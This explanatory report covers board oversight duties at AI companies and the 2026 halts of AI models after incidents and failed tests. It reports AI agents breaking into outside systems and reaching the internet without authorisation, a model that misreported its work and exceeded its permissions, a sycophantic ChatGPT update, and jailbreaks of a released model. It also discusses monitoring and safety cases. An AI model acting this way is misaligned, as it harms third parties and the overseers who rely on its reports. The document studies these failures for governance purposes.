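In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers, the senior executives below the board, owe the oversight duty too. Shareholders of McDonald's had accused its head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment at the company. The judge said officers must watch for red flags in their own area and either deal with them or report them upwards. About five weeks later he dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded once they knew of the problem.

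The scope of an officer's duty depends on the job. In a later case over drug safety at Teligent, the judge dismissed the claims against the chief financial officer because complying with drug regulations was not a core part of that role, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. At an AI company, a head of security who received a serious warning about unsafe tests would have to act on it or pass it on. An officer who withheld the warning from the directors in bad faith could be personally liable, but the directors probably would not be, because they never heard of it.

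### Dangerous but lawful systems

Food and aircraft are heavily regulated, so the warnings at Blue Bell and Boeing were also warnings about breaking the law. Courts have been much less willing to hold directors liable for misjudging an ordinary business risk. Zurn describes business risks as "shades of gray" and legal compliance risks as "black and white." In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors, who had allegedly ignored signs that the bank would lose billions on risky mortgages.

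A 2022 ruling on the software company SolarWinds involved a case closer to AI. Hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's product and used it to spy on its customers. The judge held that if a company has no legal obligation to keep criminals out, how much it spends on doing so is a business decision. He said no Delaware case had held directors liable solely for failing to oversee a business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case that would.

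*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026. A lawful but dangerous system would probably count as a business risk, and directors who considered the danger and carried on would probably not be liable. But there are two good arguments that they could be. The first is that OpenAI's own agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, whereas outsiders attacked SolarWinds. The second is that Zurn wrote, when explaining why Boeing's directors had no duty to act, that their reports showed neither lawbreaking nor "a risk of serious corporate trauma". That wording suggests that a clear enough warning of disaster could create a duty to act even if nobody was breaking the law.

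The table applies these cases to four warnings an AI company's board might receive. The last column is a prediction, since no court has decided such a case yet.

| Warning to the directors | Closest case | Likely result if they consciously ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| The company is breaking its own published safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow | Blue Bell | Possible liability, because the warning is about a breach of law |
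| The company's agents have broken into another firm's computers, and the tests are continuing | Boeing after the first 737 MAX crash | Possible liability, because serious harm has begun and may recur |
| A model can escape its sandbox, but has harmed nobody and broken no rule | SolarWinds | Probably no liability, unless disaster was clearly imminent |
| A competitor will take customers if the company delays its model | Citigroup | No liability |

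Under new safety laws, more warnings to directors are about breaking the law, and the size of the penalty makes little difference to the directors' duty. OpenAI could easily afford SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, but its directors are not allowed to treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Delaware's courts hold that a loyal director cannot knowingly make a company break the law for profit, and the business judgment rule does not protect that choice.

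Patchy regulation also has a disadvantage for directors. A separate article on Mondaq points out that AI rules are too fragmented for boards to be confident they have met a minimum standard.

### Kupor's claim about auditors' reports

The White House Accord says that outside auditors should report to an independent board committee. Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who became head of the US government's personnel office in 2025, claimed in October 2026 that such reports give directors a fiduciary duty to respond, and that directors who don't could be personally liable.

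Under the case law, if an auditor tells the committee in writing that the company is breaking the law or is about to suffer serious harm, the directors can no longer say that they didn't know. Setting the report aside without discussion could be bad faith. That duty comes from Caremark and would be the same if the company had hired the auditor without any accord. The accord itself creates no legal requirement or penalty, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains, so a company doesn't break the law merely by never appointing an auditor.

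A critical finding isn't necessarily a red flag, and directors can reject an auditor's recommendation to halt if they have considered it honestly and have reasons. Regular audits would help directors in court more often than hurt them. Strine observed that shareholders who sue usually lose when the board had a working oversight system, such as a relevant committee or outside auditors.

Kupor's claim would be much stronger if the accord became law, because an auditor who found a breach of the required controls would then be reporting a breach of law. According to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026), the accord's text states that "it may make sense to codify" the recommendations later.

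### Public benefit corporations and nonprofit parents

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve its shareholders, although judges readily accept that a costly halt may do so in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. That makes a halt easier to defend, because protecting strangers from a cyberattack is itself a legitimate reason. OpenAI's agreement with California goes further, requiring its directors to consider only the mission on safety matters.

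The balancing duty is much less useful for forcing a halt. The statute gives the public no right to sue over it. An informed director with no conflict of interest meets the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. Even if a director without a conflict fails that test, they will rarely owe damages, because the statute does not treat the failure as bad faith unless the company's charter says so. Only large shareholders can bring such a claim, and at an unlisted company such as OpenAI Group, they must together own at least 2% of the shares.

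The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to the organisation and its mission, and in practice the attorneys general of Delaware and California are best able to enforce those duties. An attorney general who sued would not face the obstacle that ends most shareholder suits.

### Who can sue, and who has

An oversight claim belongs to the company, because the company suffered the loss. A shareholder can bring it on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. But the board normally decides whether to sue, so the shareholder must first show that most of the directors could not judge the matter fairly, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. The shareholder must include specific facts about each director in the complaint, before being able to question anyone under oath.

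Close ties to the chief executive can also disqualify a director. In the Blue Bell case, the lower court found the shareholder one director short of a majority. The Supreme Court reached a majority by counting a director who owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign to name a college building after him.

Derivative plaintiffs must generally have owned shares when the alleged wrong happened. People who first bought Anthropic's shares in the November offering therefore cannot sue over what its directors did last summer. Users and hacked companies cannot enforce these duties and would have to sue under other laws.

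As of early December 2026, no shareholder is publicly known to have sued directors for ignoring a warning that an AI model was dangerous. The AI-related derivative suits of 2026 concern other issues. One filed in November accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags about copyright and biometric data (Eslinger, 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). Apple's directors face a similar copyright claim (Konnath, 2026, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). The suit against the server maker Super Micro alleges breaches of export controls (Lotshaw, 2026, *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions*). All three rely on a law that the company allegedly broke, and the Delaware cases would lead a plaintiff's lawyer to look for such a violation.

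Many other investors sue over what companies tell the market. Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) cites a count of 15 AI-related securities class actions in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. They mostly concern exaggerated claims about AI and the cost of building it. The absence of safety suits may be weak evidence of how well boards are doing, since OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded and Anthropic's began trading publicly only a few weeks ago.

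### What the minutes should show

Shareholders usually build an oversight case from the company's own papers. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect certain records before they sue, and the plaintiffs in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases both did so. Weil Gotshal (2021) therefore advised boards to document their safety work in a form they could hand over. Since 2025 the law has mostly limited inspection to formal records such as minutes and board papers. If a company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce an equivalent, which may mean the directors' emails.

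Good minutes first record which test report the directors read, which version it was, and when they received it. Blue Bell's April 2014 minutes say only that two plants' operations "were discussed briefly", which gave the directors nothing to rely on later. Board papers should also include bad results as well as good ones. Blue Bell's board had seen only the good ones.

The minutes should then name the people the directors questioned and give their main answers. After a serious warning, the directors should question the person who raised it and at least one expert who doesn't report to the managers responsible. Boeing's directors relied on Muilenburg's account of a crash that might have been his own company's fault.

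The minutes should state the decision, the alternatives the board considered, and its reasons. If the directors let the system run, they should record why they thought a halt unnecessary, who will check that the safeguards work, and when the board will review the decision. A director who disagrees should ask for the minutes to say so. Lawyers should not revise the reasons afterwards, because a record written at the time is much more convincing. But minutes showing that directors knew the company was breaking the law, and let it continue because the fine was small, would give a shareholder strong evidence of bad faith.

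## What evidence has stopped a model before release

A company that suspects an AI model is dangerous can continue working on it until someone shows that it causes harm, or stop until someone shows that it is safe. Suppose a model tries to leave its sandbox twice in a thousand test runs, and nobody knows whether the attempts could have succeeded. A company that requires proof of harm would keep testing because nothing bad has happened, while one that requires proof of safety would stop because nobody can show that the next attempt would fail.

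A company that waits for proof of harm before stopping a model will run some dangerous ones, and the proof may come from a disaster. Requiring proof of safety instead would hold back some harmless models, and a strict enough version would block every release, since no set of tests covers every situation. In practice, the large AI companies ask for proof of harm before stopping a weak model, but for some proof of safety before releasing a strong one.

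### Capability thresholds and safety cases

A company switches from one rule to the other at a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance. The company promises to strengthen its safeguards or halt if a model reaches that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares early company policies, all of which set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards were not good enough.

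OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards while developing it. The framework applies these thresholds to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

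OpenAI can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it must show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leaders decide whether they do. The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly.

A company that has to show that a system is safe can use a safety case, a type of structured argument that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough both to develop and to deploy.

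In a safety case for a training run, the main claim might be that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. That claim could rest on three others: the model seldom tries to break rules, the sandbox contains it if it does try, and monitors would catch an escape in time. Each needs its own evidence, such as test results or records of attempted break-ins. If the evidence for the sandbox fails, reviewers can see that safety now depends on the model's good behaviour and the monitors, and they can stop the run for that reason before anyone is hurt.

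### The pledge Anthropic removed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause training if a model's abilities required safeguards that were not yet in place, and to wait until they were. Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Time and Semafor reported that Anthropic now expects to hold back only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and its leaders see a significant risk of catastrophe.

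Jared Kaplan told Time that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic likewise argues in the policy that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also said that its test results were often ambiguous, which made it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It added that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without government help.

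In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models. A Risk Report resembles a safety case in that Anthropic has to argue from evidence, but a weak argument doesn't oblige the company to stop.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time that the change suggested methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models' abilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised an alarm. Boards have the same difficulty, because directors would find it much harder to notice that each of five models was slightly more dangerous than the last than to ask whether one model had crossed a threshold.

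Anthropic can also easily avoid the condition about a lead, since its own leaders judge whether it has one. In late September, thezvi argued in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic had a clear lead and could wait until the end of the year to release a new top model, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight days before OpenAI's GPT-6.2. Its leaders may have thought the lead too small or the risk too low to justify waiting.

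Anthropic delayed the start of training on new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to a TechCrunch report cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The evidence that persuaded it is not publicly known.

### The pauses after the Hugging Face attack

In response to the July attack, OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume.

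OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place (*Path to Astra*, 2026). On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

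The restart conditions were fairly specific. For example, code written by a model had to run in a stronger sandbox, and a single break-in was no longer supposed to be enough to reach the internet. An engineer can check conditions like these much more easily than a promise to resume when the company feels confident. But OpenAI wrote them after the halt had begun and decided for itself when it had met them.

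OpenAI says the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but has not given a figure. Monitoring continues to take roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. The new monitoring also introduced a small-scale requirement to prove safety. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system calls the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

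### Astra's restrictions

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The evidence came from a few days of internal evaluations and from expert assessments. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) describes the experts as outsiders, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether they were. Axios reported that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House it planned to delay the release.

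A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In early August, OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do either, but it applied the stricter controls and paused every internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet them.

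The precaution turned out to be right. Over the next three and a half weeks, Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. If OpenAI had waited for this confirmation, it would have spent most of August developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

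In the same announcement, OpenAI said the safeguards were now good enough for release, and the model went on sale as GPT-6 Astra a few days later. Reaching the highest danger level in OpenAI's policy had therefore delayed the model by about a month at most. Khaleej Times reported that when the restrictions began, Altman wrote that OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available and did not think it wise to keep powerful models for "a chosen few". The restrictions affected when and how OpenAI would release Astra, but there is no sign that the company considered not releasing it.

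OpenAI's case for release relied mostly on its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests designed to get round its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves other safeguards to block the rest. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a model may behave better when it detects a test. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, at first to a small group of testers.

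### Anthropic's and Meta's halts

Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing, as CBS News noted. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The incidents are the obvious reason, but it has not been confirmed who at Anthropic made the decision, what it cost or what conditions had to be met before the work resumed.

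Less is known about Meta. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed a model in its Muse family over safety and security concerns. He said this while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful. Khaleej Times had reported in August that Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed a break-in by one of its models during cybersecurity testing, but no public evidence connects that incident to the delay. It is hard to learn much from the case without knowing what the testers found or how long the delay lasted.

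### The 11 days after 20 September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot that it should not have been able to use. OpenAI halted training for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, although nobody is known to have been harmed. The halt was nearly as long as the training pause after the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI had just spent two months rebuilding its containment, and the incident showed that the new version still had a gap. A question to a chatbot makes sense as a reason to stop if the company must know that its containment works before it trains a model. It would hardly justify stopping if the company required proof of harm.

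InfoCom reports that OpenAI later described the pause as a competitive disadvantage that it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI did not say how large the disadvantage was, and it is unconfirmed which additional safeguards made it confident enough to resume. By November, OpenAI said it considered it responsible to train its frontier models without any live internet access.

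### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. Saachi Jain described two failures in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi. The new model was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded its authorisation by pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing.

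An unauthorised action is worse when the model also gives a false account of its work. A user can often undo the action if the model reports it, but otherwise may not find out until something breaks.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding what OpenAI calls laziness, which means giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. If an agent is asked to update a report from a database and its login doesn't work, a lazy agent stops at once, while a persistent one looks for another way in, such as a backup copy it is allowed to read or a colleague's password it is not allowed to use. Training that rewards finished tasks can encourage both workarounds unless it also penalises the agent for exceeding its permissions. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) also reports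 that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI based the decision on a separate release standard, which Jain called a "bar", because the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* doesn't set High and Critical capability thresholds for dishonesty or exceeding permission. Jain's public statements don't include scores, so outsiders can't tell how far below the bar the model fell.

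Withholding the model also cost OpenAI fairly little. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month. OpenAI had launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and a spokesperson said that others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra came out in October. Customers who might have paid for GPT-6.1 Astra could buy one of these models instead, so OpenAI still had a current range of products to sell. It also hoped to reuse the underlying base model for further reinforcement learning, which would save much of what it had spent on training.

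Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. That is believable, since an agent that misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and a company may drop it without thinking about catastrophe. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers badly wanted but that mainly endangered other people.

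The timing counts in OpenAI's favour because it announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where a new flagship model would have attracted the most attention, and when thezvi thought Anthropic had the stronger models. OpenAI never set conditions for resuming the release because it had abandoned it. GPT-6.2 later replaced the model.

### Who made these decisions

None of the coverage of these halts reports a board vote. OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September present the decisions as the company's own and mention neither its directors nor the Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to stop a release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group should at least have advised on Astra's safeguards, and the Safety and Security Committee should have overseen the leaders' decision to accept them.

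The table leaves out Anthropic's six-week training delay because its reasons are not public.

| Halt in 2026 | Evidence before it | Stated decision-maker | Length | Known cost | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training, after July | Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | "Great cost and delays", no figure | New isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements |
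| OpenAI's Astra, 7 August | Internal tests and expert assessments | OpenAI | Under a month until release | No figure | Stricter controls for each activity; adequate safeguards for release |
| Anthropic evaluations and training environments | Break-ins during testing | Anthropic | Several weeks for the training environments | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Meta's Muse model | Unspecified safety and security concerns | Meta | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
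| OpenAI training, 20 September | An agent's unauthorised internet access | OpenAI | 11 days | Competitive cost, no figure | Confidence in "additional safeguards" |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Failed alignment tests and researchers' concerns | OpenAI; Jain explained it | Never released | No figure | None; a successor replaced it |

### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day it published guidelines for making a safety case before reinforcement learning begins. The guidelines cover training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. They do not apply to a model that staff or customers already use (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

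Several guidelines concern the quality of the evidence. Developers should track whether a model realises that it is being tested, and set a threshold at which this awareness blocks the run. They should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The automated graders that score a model's work should not see its written reasoning, because a model that earns rewards for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its plans.

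OpenAI's guidelines also recommend that several senior managers review the safety case for a training run, and that each be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers should include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety case and for any incident, and OpenAI suggests including this in their performance reviews. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

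Giving each reviewer a veto makes stopping easier than continuing, because one doubtful manager is enough to stop. Under the earlier process, leaders could reject the SAG's advice. But everyone with a veto works for the chief executive, and the guidelines as reported give directors no veto. thezvi would extend it to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power is not held by one level of management alone. He also thinks a misalignment incident should count as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard prevents it. Reviewers would then hear about many more near misses.

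OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge unpredictably. An aircraft engineer can list most of the ways a wing might fail, but nobody has a comparable list for a model more capable than any before it, so an AI safety case may cover every danger its writers thought of and still miss a serious one. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to customers.

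Altman and Brockman have since proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed each agreed limit on capability. InfoCom reports that the limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

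### What the external assessors may see

A safety case is much more convincing if someone outside the company can check it. OpenAI notes that outside groups have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. These groups have mostly examined finished or nearly finished models. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent a total of six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

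On 12 September Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, announced on 16 November, are more limited. The table combines details from ITPro, Mother Jones and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see | Main limits |
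|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether monitoring would detect it | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour, monitoring systems and some researchers | Four months; OpenAI chooses the staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records | One run only in the first phase |
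| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety-case documents and some researchers | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not defined further | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The rules on publication are clearest for Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers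 would know that something was missing but not what it was.

Critics say this access falls far short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees at all. Even those two face limits. Apollo, for example, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but isn't on the approved list. Von Arx made these objections in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

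OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with pilots, but it doesn't explain why the pilots fall short of what Altman promised, because there were no standards when he made the promise either. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed.

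Thezvi welcomes the agreements and thinks well of all four groups, but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety policies and commitments. This objection matters more to a board, because directors could not learn from these assessments whether managers had really met a restart condition. A second study by Transluce, planned for early 2027, comes closest, as it should include information on how test results influence release decisions.

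### Which kinds of evidence came before a halt

More of the six halts in the earlier table followed real incidents than any other kind of evidence. Some followed more than one kind, and Meta's does not clearly fit any category.

1. A real incident came before three halts: OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's.
2. A test result came before two, the restrictions on Astra and the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra.
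3. Staff or expert judgment also came before those two, but each time with test results to support it. No halt is known to have followed from judgment alone, unless Meta's did.
4. Outside confirmation came before one at most, and only if the experts who assessed Astra in August were outsiders.
5. A failure that a second team had reproduced came before none, as far as is publicly known. OpenAI recreated parts of the Hugging Face incident as a test, but only after it had halted training, and it used the results to support Astra's release.

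Companies stopped training and testing after incidents, but delayed or withheld releases because of test results. One likely reason is that companies have long tested models before selling them, so managers see a bad result when they already have to decide whether to go ahead. A training run has no such decision point, and nobody had to justify continuing until something went wrong. OpenAI's guidelines would create one by requiring a safety case before the run begins.

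Six halts are too few for a reliable ranking, and they are not independent. Four were at OpenAI, and the Hugging Face attack probably made every company quicker to stop. All six became public within about three months, and a count ending in June would have included none of them.

The bigger problem is that most warnings that led to no halt stay inside the companies. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring, and in late June staff advised against stopping a suspicious evaluation. The public knows this largely because the attack on Hugging Face followed. Similar warnings before tests that ended harmlessly would probably never have become public. If a hundred bad test results led to two halts and three serious incidents led to three, the numbers of halts would be almost equal, but an incident would be fifty times as likely as a bad result to stop a model. Even incidents may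 seldom lead to a halt. California's attorney general alleges 80 or more losses of control, but only two pauses in OpenAI's training are publicly known to have followed such an incident.

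## What evidence has stopped a product already in use

Once customers are using a product, anyone who wants to stop it usually has to show that it has done harm. Before release, a company may withhold a strong model because nobody can show it is safe. After release, the managers have already decided it is safe enough, so stopping it means admitting they were wrong.

The cost of suspending a product is also easier to see than the cost of withholding a model, because the product's lost revenue shows up in the next quarter's accounts.

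It is often hard to show that a product caused harm, because some users would have come to harm anyway. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At the world's average suicide rate, more than 800 people in a group that size would die by suicide each week. A few deaths among users are therefore weak evidence against a product until someone reads the conversations or compares users with similar people who didn't use it.

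Withdrawing an AI system can also hurt the people who use it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that its behaviour was slightly off, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). They were mostly concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

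The rest of the evidence was favourable. The updated model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave it to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings and how much they used it. OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' unease.

OpenAI's A/B tests were unlikely to reveal the update's sycophancy, because they measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and it thinks this weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy. So it was checking the model with the same kind of data that had probably helped cause the problem.

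OpenAI staff watched users' reactions to the new ChatGPT model over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, four days after the release began. OpenAI's account does not mention the board. The company has not said what the reversal cost, but the amount was presumably small because ChatGPT stayed in service throughout.

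OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to try some updates on volunteers first. Seventeen months later, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was deceptive, which is consistent with that promise.

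The restored version later led to a more serious dispute. From August 2025, families sued OpenAI over suicides in which they believed GPT-4o had played a part, but the model stayed available to paying ChatGPT users until February 2026. The families' claims were much graver than the problem with the April update, but much harder to prove. OpenAI had been able to fix that update quickly because millions of people could see the fault and an older version was ready to replace it.

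### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

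The government had no express power to switch off a model, so it used its export-control powers to restrict who could use the models. Within hours, the order had the same effect as switching them off. Anthropic did not name the agency that issued the order, but the Department of Commerce later lifted the controls, according to a company post quoted by Willison (2026).

The US government's order to suspend access, which Anthropic received on 12 June, gave no details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, its supplier and part-owner. They had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic does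 not explain how the government learned of the report.

Anthropic obeyed but argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It had heard of no jailbreak that led to harm, and it thought that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases of advanced models.

Anthropic then tried the Amazon researchers' examples on other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the suspension did little to protect anyone, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and the public knows the government's reasons mainly from Anthropic.

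To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after a suspension of about 18 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a "fragile truce". Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, and it has not published what the suspension cost.

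The company has since proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they couldn't get from existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, or was easy to find. A board could use the scale to decide in advance how serious a jailbreak must be before the company suspends a model.

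### Cruise's driverless cars

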